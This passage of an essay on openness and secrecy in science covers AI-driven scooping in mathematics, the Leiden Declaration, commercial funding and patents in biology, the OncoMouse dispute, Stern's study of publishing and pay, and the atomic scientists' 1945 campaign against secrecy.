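The Fields Medallist Terence Tao responded to the Navier–Stokes dispute on the day of OpenAI's announcement, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). He wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it". He feared that researchers would respond by "no longer sharing any promising research directions", and that this would reverse centuries of open science. He had already compared good open problems to a resource that people are mining faster than it can renew itself, and Anderson similarly called a published list of them a bullseye.

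The sharing he had in mind mostly happens before publication. Mathematicians usually discuss a new idea in seminars and share it with experts before they post a paper, as The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* described in August. Few of them could compete with a well-resourced rival who overheard the idea. Buckmaster's rival had thousands of agents, and Willison estimated that the text they produced would have cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's best available model.

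But faster rivals can also give scientists a reason to publish. In the two-laboratory race, if a rival is nine times as fast, it is worth publishing a first step that earns only a tenth as much credit as the next, because somebody else will soon find it anyway. AI should therefore lead mathematicians to publish finished results sooner, as it did with Buckmaster and Alpöge. Sharing an idea that earns no credit, however, used to be fairly safe, because a colleague who heard it in a seminar would need months to use it and might have invited its author to help. If a machine can do the work in days, a mathematician who thinks mainly of credit should say nothing until the theorem is done. Mathematicians could then publish finished proofs faster than ever but rarely discuss unfinished ones.

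Tao's warning is about incentives, and a mathematician committed to openness would resist them. A mathematician who shares only while others do might stop giving seminars once a few colleagues did.

### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians had begun organising before the September dispute. About sixty researchers met at Leiden University in September 2025 to discuss how automation was affecting their field, and a smaller group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and 4,445 people have signed it.

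Much of it concerns credit. It says that models trained on published mathematics often return results without citing the people whose work they combine, and that companies announce discoveries in press releases and blog posts, often with no paper that anyone could evaluate. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, try to find and credit earlier work, and follow the principles of open science. It also says that results should still go through peer review.

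In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who led the project, said that free access to papers lets anyone build on new research, while technology companies often keep key details private. He gave the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that the system had solved three hard competition problems, but a journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later.

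The declaration also says that nobody should use mathematicians' work as training data without their consent. This is in tension with communalism and closer to the counter-norm that Mitroff described, since it gives discoverers a say over who uses their findings. One could reply that scientists gave their findings away in return for credit, and that companies broke this bargain by building models that draw on a thousand papers and cite none of them. On that view, the demand for consent defends the bargain, and many signatories might not need it if attribution were reliable.

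Anger at the companies grew after September. Voss (2026) reported in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields Medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

### Has anyone measured a fall in sharing?

Campbell's team surveyed life scientists again in 2013. According to Medical Xpress (2015), scientists refused the same share of requests as in 2000, but the average respondent made 15 requests for data or materials, up from 8.4. Only 6.6 of the 15 went to other scientists. The rest went to third parties such as public archives, so the total number of successful requests rose considerably. Fear of being scooped had not noticeably eased, but scientists depended less on their rivals' willingness to share.

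That survey predates AI systems that do research, and mathematics has no comparable series of figures. Tao wrote only that incentives "may" now point towards secrecy. Surveys had already found that scientists in general endorse openness. The signatures on the Leiden Declaration show that thousands of mathematicians do too, but not how many still discuss unfinished work.

Researchers could test whether the fear of being scooped makes scientists more secretive by counting lists of open problems and seminar talks on unfinished work, or by recording how long scientists hold a result between verifying it and posting it. Buckmaster and Alpöge held theirs for sixteen days, and would have held it longer if nobody had talked. Counting papers would not settle the question and might mislead, because faster rivals give people a reason to publish finished results sooner.

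## What commercial funding and patents change

If scientists share only because it benefits them, they should share less when someone pays them to keep quiet. American universities have provided a test of this since 1980, when the Bayh-Dole Act allowed them to patent discoveries made with federal money, license them to companies and keep the revenue. Universities received 434 US patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003, according to *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007).

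### Why patents and sponsors delay papers

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the application. The invention has to be new when the owner applies, so in most countries a scientist who describes it in a paper, talk or poster before applying loses the right to patent it. American law allows an application up to a year after the disclosure, but a university that also wants European protection can't rely on that. The scientist therefore has to wait while the university decides whether to patent the invention and a lawyer drafts the application. Once the application is filed, the scientist can safely publish, so a patent alone should delay a paper by weeks or months.

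Some scientists resent even temporary secrecy for a patent. A university commercialization office asked one of the Australian synthetic biologists interviewed for *“Open science” meets commercial realities* to "say nothing" until a certain stage of the patent process. The biologist objected that "we cannot do that as academics". Another said that publication policies pushed researchers to share everything and patent policies to share nothing, so researchers had to choose for themselves. Some interviewees avoided the commercialization office.

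Companies that fund research often require the right to review a manuscript before researchers submit it to a journal, so that they can remove their own confidential information or apply for a patent. Walsh and colleagues think a modest delay may be reasonable in exchange for access to a company's technology. But a sponsor that wants a head start on competitors, or hopes to hide unfavorable findings about a drug, has a reason to prolong the delay or prevent publication.

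### Industry money and the people who seek it

The health policy researcher David Blumenthal and his colleagues (1997) surveyed life scientists at the fifty American universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They received 2,167 replies, a response rate of 64 per cent. About 20 per cent of respondents said that publication of their results had been delayed by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The question covered delays to apply for a patent, negotiate over one, protect a scientific lead or slow the spread of unwelcome results, among other reasons. About 9 per cent had refused to share results with other university scientists.

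The 20 per cent overstates the effect of commerce because it includes scientists who delayed only to protect a lead over rivals. Blumenthal's team therefore compared scientists with and without commercial ties, adjusting for other differences. The odds of a long delay were 1.34 times as high for scientists in a research relationship with industry, and 3.15 times as high for those commercializing their own work. If 15 per cent of scientists without such ties had long delays, these ratios would imply long delays for about 19 per cent of those in industry relationships and 36 per cent of those commercializing their work.

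Blumenthal concluded that withholding was not widespread but more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* describes a later survey by his team, which found that scientists who withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. Withholding thus seems to depend less on a sponsor's grant than on a scientist's own stake in a product.

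Entrepreneurial scientists may have been more secretive before they had anything to sell, in which case commercial funding didn't make them so. The German study *Delay and secrecy* adjusted for differences between academics who get outside sponsorship and those who don't, and industry sponsorship was still associated with restrictions on disclosure. The adjustment can't remove every difference, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole association to the kind of person who looks for a sponsor.

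Differences between fields are larger than most of these differences between individuals. *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 7,103 active faculty in nine fields about whether they disclosed results before publication. According to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*, about 75 per cent of mathematicians, social scientists and biologists had, compared with 55 per cent of engineers and 40 per cent of computer scientists. Only about 6 per cent of all respondents disclosed early ideas before they were sure of the results.

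Thursby's team related 70 per cent of the variation between fields to scientists' beliefs about norms, competition and commercialization. That figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how much commercialization matters on its own. The three are also hard to separate, because a field with a large market may attract more rivals, and its members may come to see secrecy as normal.

### Patents and materials

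In autumn 2004, Walsh, Cho and Cohen surveyed a random sample of academic biomedical researchers to learn whether patents stop academics from using one another's discoveries. They received 414 replies, a response rate of 40 per cent. Only 32 of the 381 who answered the relevant question believed that they had used knowledge covered by somebody else's patent in the previous two years. Four of the 32 had changed their approach because they had difficulty getting access, and five had lost more than a month. None had abandoned a project, and almost none had paid a fee.

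The main reason seems to be that academics ignore patents. Only 5 per cent of respondents regularly checked for them, and only 2 per cent had started checking since 2002, when an American court made clear in *Madey v. Duke* that academic researchers have no general exemption from patent law. Researchers whose universities had warned them to be careful were hardly more likely to check than the rest. The law professor Rebecca Eisenberg reviewed this and similar surveys in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (2008) and found that many researchers did not know about relevant patents or did not worry about them.

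Scientists had much more trouble getting materials, such as cell lines, proteins and genetically modified animals, than they had with patents. They can ignore a patent, but they can't use a sample if its only owner won't share it. Owners often ask for a signed agreement before they send anything, and companies ask for more than academics do.

| | Academic supplier | Company supplier |
|---|---|---|
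| Requests not fulfilled | 18% | 33% |
| Requests that led to a demand for an agreement | 35% | 70% |
| Agreements that restricted publication | 18% | 58% |
| Agreements that claimed rights over later inventions | 29% | 63% |

Companies tried to restrict publication in about 41 per cent of requests, and academics in about 6 per cent (the second row multiplied by the third). The company figures come from only a few dozen requests, so they are rough, but the gap is large.

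Academics reported turning down 6 per cent of requests from other academics and 31 per cent of requests from industry. They may have thought the duty to share applied only among scientists who would share in return, or seen less to gain from helping a company that might never publish or cite them.

Walsh and colleagues also found that scientists with a history of business activity refused slightly more requests, but industry funding made no statistically significant difference. Each additional competing laboratory was associated with about 8 per cent more refusals, so rivalry, the subject of the earlier surveys of geneticists, had a clearer effect than industry funding. Patents on the requested material made no significant difference to whether scientists received it.

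### Does a patent close a result or open it?

Defenders of patents argue that patenting is an alternative to secrecy. An applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. A company that couldn't get a patent might keep the invention secret. Once a university has applied for a patent, its scientists can publish without losing the commercial rights.

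The economists Murray and Stern, in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge* (2005), studied 169 discoveries that scientists had both patented and published. These cases support defenders of patenting, since the patents clearly did not prevent publication, but other scientists might still have avoided building on the work. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, so each paper circulated for a while before its patent took effect. Murray and Stern compared citations before and after the grant, using papers without patents from the same journal to account for how citations normally rise and fall as a paper ages.

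After a patent was granted, citations to the paper fell 9 to 17 per cent below the level Murray and Stern expected. The drop grew over time and was largest for papers by public-sector authors. Because they followed the same papers before and after the grant, the drop is unlikely to be explained by differences between scientists who apply for patents and those who don't. It is evidence about how patents affect other people's use of a finding, but provides little evidence on whether patents make discoverers more secretive.

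The fall in citations is surprising if so few academics check for patents. Some may have heard from the patent owner, since 5 per cent of Walsh's respondents said that they or their institution had received a letter about a relevant patent. Others may have kept using the finding but stopped citing it to avoid drawing attention to themselves. In that case, research would have suffered less than the fall in citations suggests.

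In a 2008 review, Cohen and Walsh concluded that academics seldom use patents to exclude one another, and can exclude one another more easily by withholding information or materials. A patent need not hide anything, as defenders of patents say, but it does not oblige its owner to send anyone a sample, and some owners use patents to dictate how other scientists work.

### The OncoMouse

In the early 1980s Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart, of Harvard, engineered a mouse that was prone to cancer and passed the trait on to its offspring. They applied for a patent in June 1984 and published a paper about the mouse the same year. The chemical company DuPont had funded the research in return for exclusive commercial rights. Harvard received the patent, the first granted on a mammal, in April 1988. DuPont then controlled who could use the mouse, known as OncoMouse, and on what terms.

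In the Science History Institute's *The Mouse That Changed Science*, Ken Paigen, a former director of the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, explains that a strong custom obliged mouse geneticists to give a new mouse to anyone who asked once they had published a description of it. The laboratory, which breeds and distributes research mice, also benefited from sharing. After a fire killed tens of thousands of its mice in 1947, scientists around the country sent back breeding pairs descended from its own stock.

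An OncoMouse cost $50, while the Jackson Laboratory charged $5 for a mouse and colleagues charged nothing. Scientists complained about the price and about DuPont's other terms. The company restricted breeding, demanded oversight of publications and wanted a share of any commercial breakthrough made with the mouse, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Patented Animal Is Still Leading the Way on Cancer Research*, which quotes Fiona Murray's study of the dispute.

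Harold Varmus, a Nobel Prize-winning cancer researcher who made his own mice, said it would never have occurred to him to protect them, because "I didn't think it was property". As director of the NIH, he could negotiate with DuPont. In 1998 the NIH and DuPont agreed on terms for Cre-lox, another patented technology, which lets researchers alter a gene only in chosen tissues. An agreement on the OncoMouse took effect in July 1999.

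Under the NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999), government scientists could use the technology for free in noncommercial research and give mice they had made to nonprofit institutions. DuPont promised similar terms to nonprofit institutions with NIH funding. In exchange, the NIH accepted that a company wanting such a mouse would have to buy a licence from DuPont. The NIH also agreed to tell DuPont which company was asking and to supply DuPont with mice for its own research.

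The scientists won back free exchange among themselves but did not overturn the patent. Murray argues, in an article whose abstract appears in Crim Happens' *American Journal of Sociology 116(2)* (2010), that scientists used commercial tools for their own purposes and kept a distinct boundary between academic and commercial science. The agreement drew that boundary by making the price of a mouse depend on who was using it.

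Scientists who wanted to turn their research into treatments had to cross the boundary between nonprofit and commercial research, and some continued to complain. DuPont told CBS News that it had 170 licences with nonprofit institutions and 24 commercial agreements, and that it was "very supportive" of research. The dispute also reached Europe. In 1994, Klaus Rajewsky of the University of Cologne made a mouse whose genes researchers could alter in a particular type of cell at a particular time. DuPont's patents slowed the mouse's spread to other laboratories, although Rajewsky had never considered patenting it himself. He told Jaffe, in *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice*, that "we didn't work that way".

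The mouse geneticists' anger fits both accounts of why scientists share. They were defending a rule they had followed for decades, despite the cost of keeping and shipping mice, but they were also defending their supply of cheap mice. Varmus's case is better evidence of commitment, because he gave away mice that he might have patented, though he made them before patents on animals became common.

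### How much sharing is lost

Academics did not choose when the NIH agreements took effect or which mice they covered, so the effect of the agreements is easier to separate from differences between researchers. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on the affected mice with research on other mice, before and after the agreements. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to more varied lines of research without reducing the creation of new engineered mice, so DuPont's terms had been holding research back. The recovery also suggests that a field can return to openness when the terms improve, which Mukherjee and Stern's model of successive generations did not guarantee. However, mouse geneticists had never stopped believing in free exchange, and a field that had stopped believing in it might recover more slowly.

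For most academic biologists, commercial money has delayed publication or changed who gets access to materials, but it has seldom ended sharing, partly because there was little of it. Only 19 per cent of Walsh's respondents had any industry funding, and it made up 4 per cent of the average research budget.

Trouble getting research materials can be much more common in a few fields than it is on average. Walsh and colleagues also surveyed 93 academics who worked on three heavily patented proteins important in cancer and immune disease. Among those studying one of them, NF-kB, 39 per cent had industry funding and 32 per cent had failed to get the last material they asked for. Both figures were 19 per cent in the random sample. The NF-kB researchers also reported abandoning projects for lack of materials three or four times as often. Yet researchers on another of the proteins, CTLA-4, had trouble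 at about the usual rate even though 30 per cent had industry funding. With about thirty people in each group, these differences are only suggestive.

Requests for materials were much less likely to succeed when the material was a drug or a potential drug, and 70 per cent of the agreements that academics received for these materials restricted publication. The interest account predicts this, since secrecy is worth most for drugs. But nearly all these scientists still worked for institutions that rewarded them for publishing, so sponsors' money competed with the ordinary rewards of science rather than replacing them.

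## What scientists give up in pay for the freedom to publish

A company that employs a scientist can go further than a sponsor can, forbidding papers altogether and paying a higher salary to make up for it. Economists call the resulting pay gap between jobs a compensating wage difference. People accept less pay for a job with a feature they value, or demand more for a job without it, which is also why dangerous work often pays extra. If scientists accept lower salaries in order to publish, the size of the cut measures how much openness costs them. Economists attribute the cut to a "taste for science", meaning a preference for choosing problems and publishing results, apart from pay.

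Comparing the salaries of scientists who publish with those of scientists who don't won't show how much pay scientists give up to publish, because the two groups differ in ability. Suppose, using invented salaries, that companies always pay 20 per cent less for a job that allows papers. A strong biologist could earn $80,000 without papers or $64,000 with them, and a weaker one $55,000 or $44,000. If the strong biologist takes the job with papers and the weaker one takes the job without, the one who publishes earns $9,000 more, so publishing seems to raise pay. Strong scientists probably choose jobs that allow papers more often, since they win more races for priority and so get more credit from publishing.

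### Several offers to the same biologist

Scott Stern, an economist then at MIT, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. A biologist finishing a postdoc often receives several job offers before accepting one. The biologist's ability is the same whichever employer makes the offer, so a difference in salary between the offers must come from something else. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (1999), Stern surveyed 107 biologists, whom he found through research institutions, job fairs and a résumé website. Of these, 66 had at least two offers of research jobs, for a total of 166 offers. The average starting salary was about $62,000.

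His basic equation was

ln(salaryᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + θ × publishᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here i is a biologist and j is one of that biologist's offers. "Publish" equals 1 if the job allows papers and 0 if it doesn't, and e covers everything the equation leaves out. The term aᵢ is the biologist's general level of pay, which reflects ability and anything else that stays the same across the offers. θ is the effect of permission to publish. Because the equation uses the logarithm of salary, a θ of −0.27 means that offers with permission paid about 24 per cent less, which Stern rounds to 25 per cent in the summary.

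| Comparison | θ | Salary when the job allows papers |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | +0.03 | 3% higher |
| Offers to the same biologist | −0.27 | 24% lower |
| Same, allowing for the type of employer | −0.18 | 16% lower |
| Same biologist, non-academic offers only, allowing for bonuses, stock options and promotion | −0.14 | 13% lower |
| Same biologist, allowing for other scientific features of the job | −0.06 | 6% lower |

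The first figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The second shows how much differences in ability had hidden in the simple comparison. Those differences were large. Stern estimated that a biologist a quarter of the way up the pay ranking could earn nearly 40 per cent less than the median biologist, and one three quarters of the way up nearly 40 per cent more.

The 25 per cent figure is nevertheless fragile. About 91 per cent of the offers allowed publication, so only about ten did not. The estimate depends on the few biologists who had offers of both kinds, because the pay difference can't be measured for someone whose offers all allowed publication. Statistical uncertainty alone makes any discount between about 5 and nearly 40 per cent plausible.

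The last row of the table raises a different difficulty. Stern also asked how strongly each employer encouraged papers and whether it would let the biologist continue postdoctoral research. Employers that encouraged papers more strongly were more likely to permit them and to let biologists continue their research. When Stern put these features in the same equation, the estimate for permission to publish fell almost to zero, while offers that let biologists continue their research still paid about 16 per cent less. He concluded that he couldn't separate permission to publish from the strength of a company's incentives to publish. His biologists seem to have accepted less pay for a package of academic freedoms, and they may have valued choosing their own problems more than publishing the results.

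Stern published a revised version in 2004. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, reports that the revision used 164 offers to the same number of biologists as the 1999 version and gave a discount of about 20 per cent (θ = −0.19). This is close to the 1999 estimates that allowed for other features of the jobs. Without comparing offers to the same person, the estimate was again small and positive. Stern also checked that the offers biologists accepted resembled those they turned down, and that people with several offers resembled people with one.

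These checks can't rule out some other difference between the jobs. A company may forbid papers because the work is close to a product, and may pay more because that work is valuable to it or has tighter deadlines. Stern allowed for bonuses, stock options, promotion prospects and the type of employer, but a short survey can't capture everything that makes a job worth more.

### Two effects on pay

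Permission to publish can also raise a scientist's pay. A company whose scientists publish may learn of outside discoveries sooner and judge them better, which makes its research more productive, and the scientists may bargain for a share of the gain. Stern called this the productivity effect. He used the term "preference effect" for scientists' willingness to accept less money for a job that lets them publish.

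In a simplified form of his model, the proportional change in pay when a company lets its scientists publish is φβ − α. Here α is the share of salary a scientist would give up in order to publish, β is the company's gain from having a publishing scientist, as a share of the same salary, and φ is the fraction of that gain that goes to the scientist. If a scientist would give up 30 per cent, the company gains 10 per cent and the scientist gets half of that gain, pay falls by 25 per cent. An estimate based only on salaries would therefore understate the taste for science by five percentage points.

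Stern's negative estimates therefore mean that the preference effect outweighed whatever part of the productivity gain reached scientists' pay. Companies may still have gained from publishing, but Stern thought earlier research had exaggerated how much. Rebecca Henderson and Iain Cockburn had found that drug companies with strong incentives to publish were about 40 per cent more productive in research. If such companies pay scientists 20 per cent less, and salaries make up two-thirds of their research budget, they can hire nearly 15 per cent more scientists on the same budget. Lower pay would then account for well over a third of the apparent gain.

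### Asking scientists to name a price

Stern's discount is a market average, so it doesn't show how much individual scientists differ. To measure those differences, Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann (2011) surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists for *The Price of Silence*. Respondents gave the lowest salary they would accept for each of two industrial research jobs that differed only in whether the company let them publish. The difference between the two salaries is the price that person puts on publishing.

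The extra pay that scientists wanted in return for giving up publishing varied widely. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a larger version of the study, covered more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would have refused to give up publishing at almost any price. The median candidate wanted 18 per cent more pay, and 24 per cent put no value on publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Among those most likely to look for industrial research jobs, more than a third would have given it up for nothing. Some seemed to regard writing papers as a burden.

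The questions were hypothetical, so respondents could exaggerate their devotion to science without consequence. If they did, even more of them would give up publishing for no extra pay than their answers suggest. But people who had never worked under a ban on publishing may not have known how much they would mind it.

Sauermann and Roach distinguished scientists who valued papers mainly for their help in the job market from those who valued them as a way to advance knowledge. Among scientists who thought publishing equally important, those who wanted to advance knowledge asked for a larger raise to give it up. This makes sense because a higher salary now can replace the higher salary that papers would have brought later, but it can't replace a contribution to knowledge as easily.

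The same distinction matters to employers. A scientist who accepts low pay to build a publication record will later want a raise or use the record to get another job. Someone who likes contributing to science may stay at the lower salary. Sauermann and Roach also suggested that scientists who publish for recognition might be content with patents if colleagues admired patents as much as papers, but that those who care about disclosure itself would not.

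The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. Only about 9 per cent of the offers in Stern's sample forbade papers, while 24 per cent of the doctoral candidates would have given up papers without asking for more money. If companies could pick out those candidates, they could fill all their secretive jobs without paying extra, and the discount Stern found should not exist. One possible reason it does is that companies can't tell in advance who is indifferent. Another is that candidates who thought themselves very able, or who trained at leading institutions, asked for more to give up publishing, so a company that wants both secrecy and the best scientists has to pay more. A third is that Stern's secretive jobs paid more for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

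### Who goes into industry

Scientists who care least about publishing are the most likely to apply for jobs that restrict it. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred universities. The students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to a finished product.

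A change of employer is an uncertain test of a scientist's commitment to openness. A scientist who joins a company and stops publishing may have given up a belief in openness for money, or may never have cared much about publishing. Doctoral students' career plans also change before any company has hired them. Inside Higher Ed describes a survey by Roach and Sauermann that followed students at 39 American research universities through their training. About 80 per cent began with an interest in an academic career. By the end, 55 per cent still had that interest and 25 per cent had lost it. Some of those who lost it may have lost interest in publishing as well, though a student can tire of insecure university jobs and still want to write papers.

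Surveys of people who have already chosen industry can't show whether their views on publishing came before or after that choice. A student who chooses a company job for family reasons may then decide that papers never mattered much.

### Why companies let scientists publish

Companies differ widely in how they treat publishing by their scientists. In the 1990s the biotechnology company Genentech resembled a university department, and its scientists' promotion depended on their reputation outside the company. Stern quotes an executive at another company who asked "why should I let my people publish?" and thought they should spend the time looking for drugs.

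One answer to that executive is recruitment, which Apple gave as a reason for opening up its artificial intelligence research, according to SiliconANGLE (2016). But the saving on salaries may be smaller than Stern's discount suggests. Able scientists expected higher pay than others whether or not they could publish, so a company that allows papers still has to pay them more than other scientists, though less than if it banned publishing.

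Companies also want access to other people's research. Anyone can read a journal, but scientists who publish hear of results earlier, referee papers, go to better conferences and find collaborators in universities. Economists describe papers as a "ticket of admission" to this world. According to IESE, a business school, publications can also improve a company's reputation among academics, help it commercialize its technology and raise its share price. A company may therefore want papers more than its scientists do, and Sauermann and Roach's 2011 working paper suggests that some companies may have to pay their scientists to publish.

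A company must weigh these benefits against what it spends on publishing and the help its papers give to competitors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that for each scientist a company gains $10,000 a year from outside contacts and spends $8,000 on conferences and on checking papers for secrets. It also saves any extra salary the scientist would have demanded for a job that didn't allow publishing. The company will allow papers as long as its net gain, $2,000 plus the salary saving, is greater than the value of what competitors learn from them.

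| Extra salary the scientist wants for a job without papers | Company forbids papers if they help competitors by more than |
|---|---|
| $0 | $2,000 |
| $18,000 | $20,000 |
| $40,000 | $42,000 |

The scientist's taste for science matters a lot when the secrets are worth little. If a paper would give away $15,000 worth of knowledge, the company will let the second and third scientists publish but not the first. If it would give away $100,000 worth, the company will forbid papers and pay all three what they ask. A company can therefore become secretive just because its results become more valuable to competitors, even if its scientists stay the same. Patenting a result first reduces what the company loses by publishing it, because competitors who read the paper still can't use the invention freely.

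The economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built on Stern's finding with a related theory, which Williams summarises in her course. They assumed that scientists accept lower pay for control over their own research, rather than for the freedom to publish. In their example, a drug is worth $10 billion if it passes ten stages of research and nothing if it fails any of them. If each stage has an even chance of success (a figure added here for illustration), the project is worth about $10 million before the first stage and $5 billion before the last. Saving on salaries matters at the first stage, so it makes sense to do the work in a university, where scientists cost less because they choose their own problems. By the last stage, salaries are trivial compared with the prize, so it is worth paying scientists more to work for a company that can tell them exactly what to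 do.

If permission to publish works the same way as control over research, scientists' willingness to accept lower pay for it will protect openness most in early research, when results are furthest from the market, and hardly at all once a product is near.

### What a price proves

Accepting lower pay for the right to publish is evidence that scientists value something publishing gives them. It is stronger evidence than agreeing with a norm in a questionnaire, at least when the salaries are real. But publishing brings several benefits, so a belief that results belong to everyone is only one possible reason for accepting less.

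The career benefit of publishing could alone explain a large pay cut. A biologist who chooses a $60,000 job that allows publishing over a $70,800 job that doesn't, the 18 per cent difference that the median candidate wanted, loses $32,400 over three years. If the papers then lead to a job that pays $4,000 a year more than the biologist could otherwise have got, the extra pay makes up the loss in just over eight years. As Williams points out, nothing in Stern's study rules out this explanation. Stern allowed for the chance of promotion within the company, but publications are most useful for getting a job somewhere else.

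Both Stern and the team of Sauermann and Roach also studied people at the start of their careers, when papers help later job prospects most. Scientists a few years from retirement would make a better test, because they have little to gain from impressing a future employer. If they gave up a lot of pay to publish, that would point to some other motive, although that motive might still be a liking for recognition.

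The price also depends on how much a person wants or needs money. In the 2014 study, the price of publishing was lower among people who cared more about pay. If two scientists believed equally strongly in openness, the one with debts and three children could still accept a lower price. A low price is therefore weak evidence that a scientist cares little about openness, and a comfortable income may partly explain a high one.

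The candidates who wanted more money to stop publishing because they cared about advancing knowledge were probably sincere, even though most of them would have stopped for a high enough salary. People give up things they sincerely value when the alternative is good enough, and a scientist might think that a well-paid job developing a useful drug does more good than a few papers. Some philosophers would object to putting a price on a moral commitment, and would say that someone who thinks secrecy is wrong should regard a raise for keeping quiet as a bribe. On this view, the only committed scientists in the survey were those who refused virtually any sum, but that standard is too strict.

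The pay scientists will give up to publish is a measure of how much pressure their belief in openness will withstand. By the survey's figures, an 18 per cent raise would be enough to get about half of the candidates to give up publishing, including some who valued it a good deal. An employer that can fill its jobs from that half doesn't need to persuade the rest.

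## The atomic scientists' campaign against secrecy after 1945

Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, were organising against secrecy in peacetime. They had kept quiet about their work for years, and some physicists had held back papers on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, before any government required them to. In October 1945 the United States Congress began considering a bill that would most affect the Manhattan Project scientists, under which a scientist could be imprisoned for up to ten years for breaking the rules of atomic secrecy.

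The government did not want complete silence either. When President Truman announced the bombing on 6 August, he said the United States did not normally withhold scientific knowledge from the world but would not yet reveal how it made the bomb, as *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy* recounts. Days later the government published an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, which explained the physics of a chain reaction and the basic techniques for making bomb material but said little about how to assemble a weapon. The Smyth report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation, according to *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021).

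### The May-Johnson bill

On 3 October Truman (1945) asked Congress for a commission to control atomic energy, with security rules and penalties. The bill that followed carried the names of Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, but lawyers working with the War Department had drafted it. It gave the commission control over all research on nuclear fission and allowed a serving military officer to run it.

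Thorfin Hogness, a chemist who had directed a division of the project's Chicago laboratory, described the penalties in the University of Chicago Magazine. Anyone who broke a rule, even innocently, could get 30 days in prison or a $500 fine. A wilful or grossly negligent breach carried up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The commission could also have people dismissed without a conviction. Hogness found it hard to believe that the drafters had consulted any scientist.

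Some eminent scientists supported the bill, however. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime research for the government, testified for it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, with some misgivings, but that many of the scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, opposed it.

May allowed only one day of hearings. The physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Condon and the chemist Harold Urey called this a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby, and May added a second day. At that hearing, Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson warned that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field.

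Scientists had by then formed associations at the main project sites, and in early November these united as the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Wanganui Chronicle's *Atomic Power* (1945) reported that the federation included more than 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers who had produced the bomb. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists and at its height had about 3,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. It began with a small Washington office and one secretary but had allies in the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large union federation.

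Private persuasion worked less well. Oppenheimer told Truman that scientists had blood on their hands, and Truman said afterwards that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer again. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) describes how William Higinbotham, the Federation's chairman, then asked the advertising industry to help scientists reach the public.

By then the bill was dead. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had held it up, and Truman had withdrawn his support. Senator Brien McMahon's new committee spent weeks learning nuclear physics from scientists, and McMahon introduced a replacement bill on 20 December. In February Truman (1946) wrote that the new commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians".

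### The claim that there was no secret

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that the Federation's founders argued there was "no secret to be kept". The slogan meant that physicists abroad already knew the basic science and Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work, so other countries would build one within a few years, whatever Americans hid. The founders also argued that secrecy would slow American research and make the public feel safer than it was, and that the only real protection was an international agreement to control atomic energy.

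People could accept some of these claims without the others. Truman told Congress that the essential theory was "already widely known", but he still wanted security rules and refused to discuss manufacturing processes with other countries. These views were consistent, because a physicist can know why a bomb explodes without knowing how to make one.

### What outsiders could work out

The claim about basic physics was the strongest. Many papers on fission had appeared before the war, including a famous 1939 paper in which Niels Bohr and John Wheeler explained how it works. In *Atomic Weapons*, Oppenheimer (1946) said that the work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had involved "little of fundamental discovery".

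Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tested the claim in the autumn of 1945. They had worked on radar during the war and knew nothing secret about the bomb. Using the Smyth report and published physics, they gave one another seminars on how it might work and compiled their notes into a book. Smyth had mentioned only the "obvious method" of firing one piece of bomb material into another. The Pennsylvania group added that one could compress the material by "a spherically symmetrical implosion". This was a simplified form of the design used in the Nagasaki bomb, a design the government kept secret until 1951.

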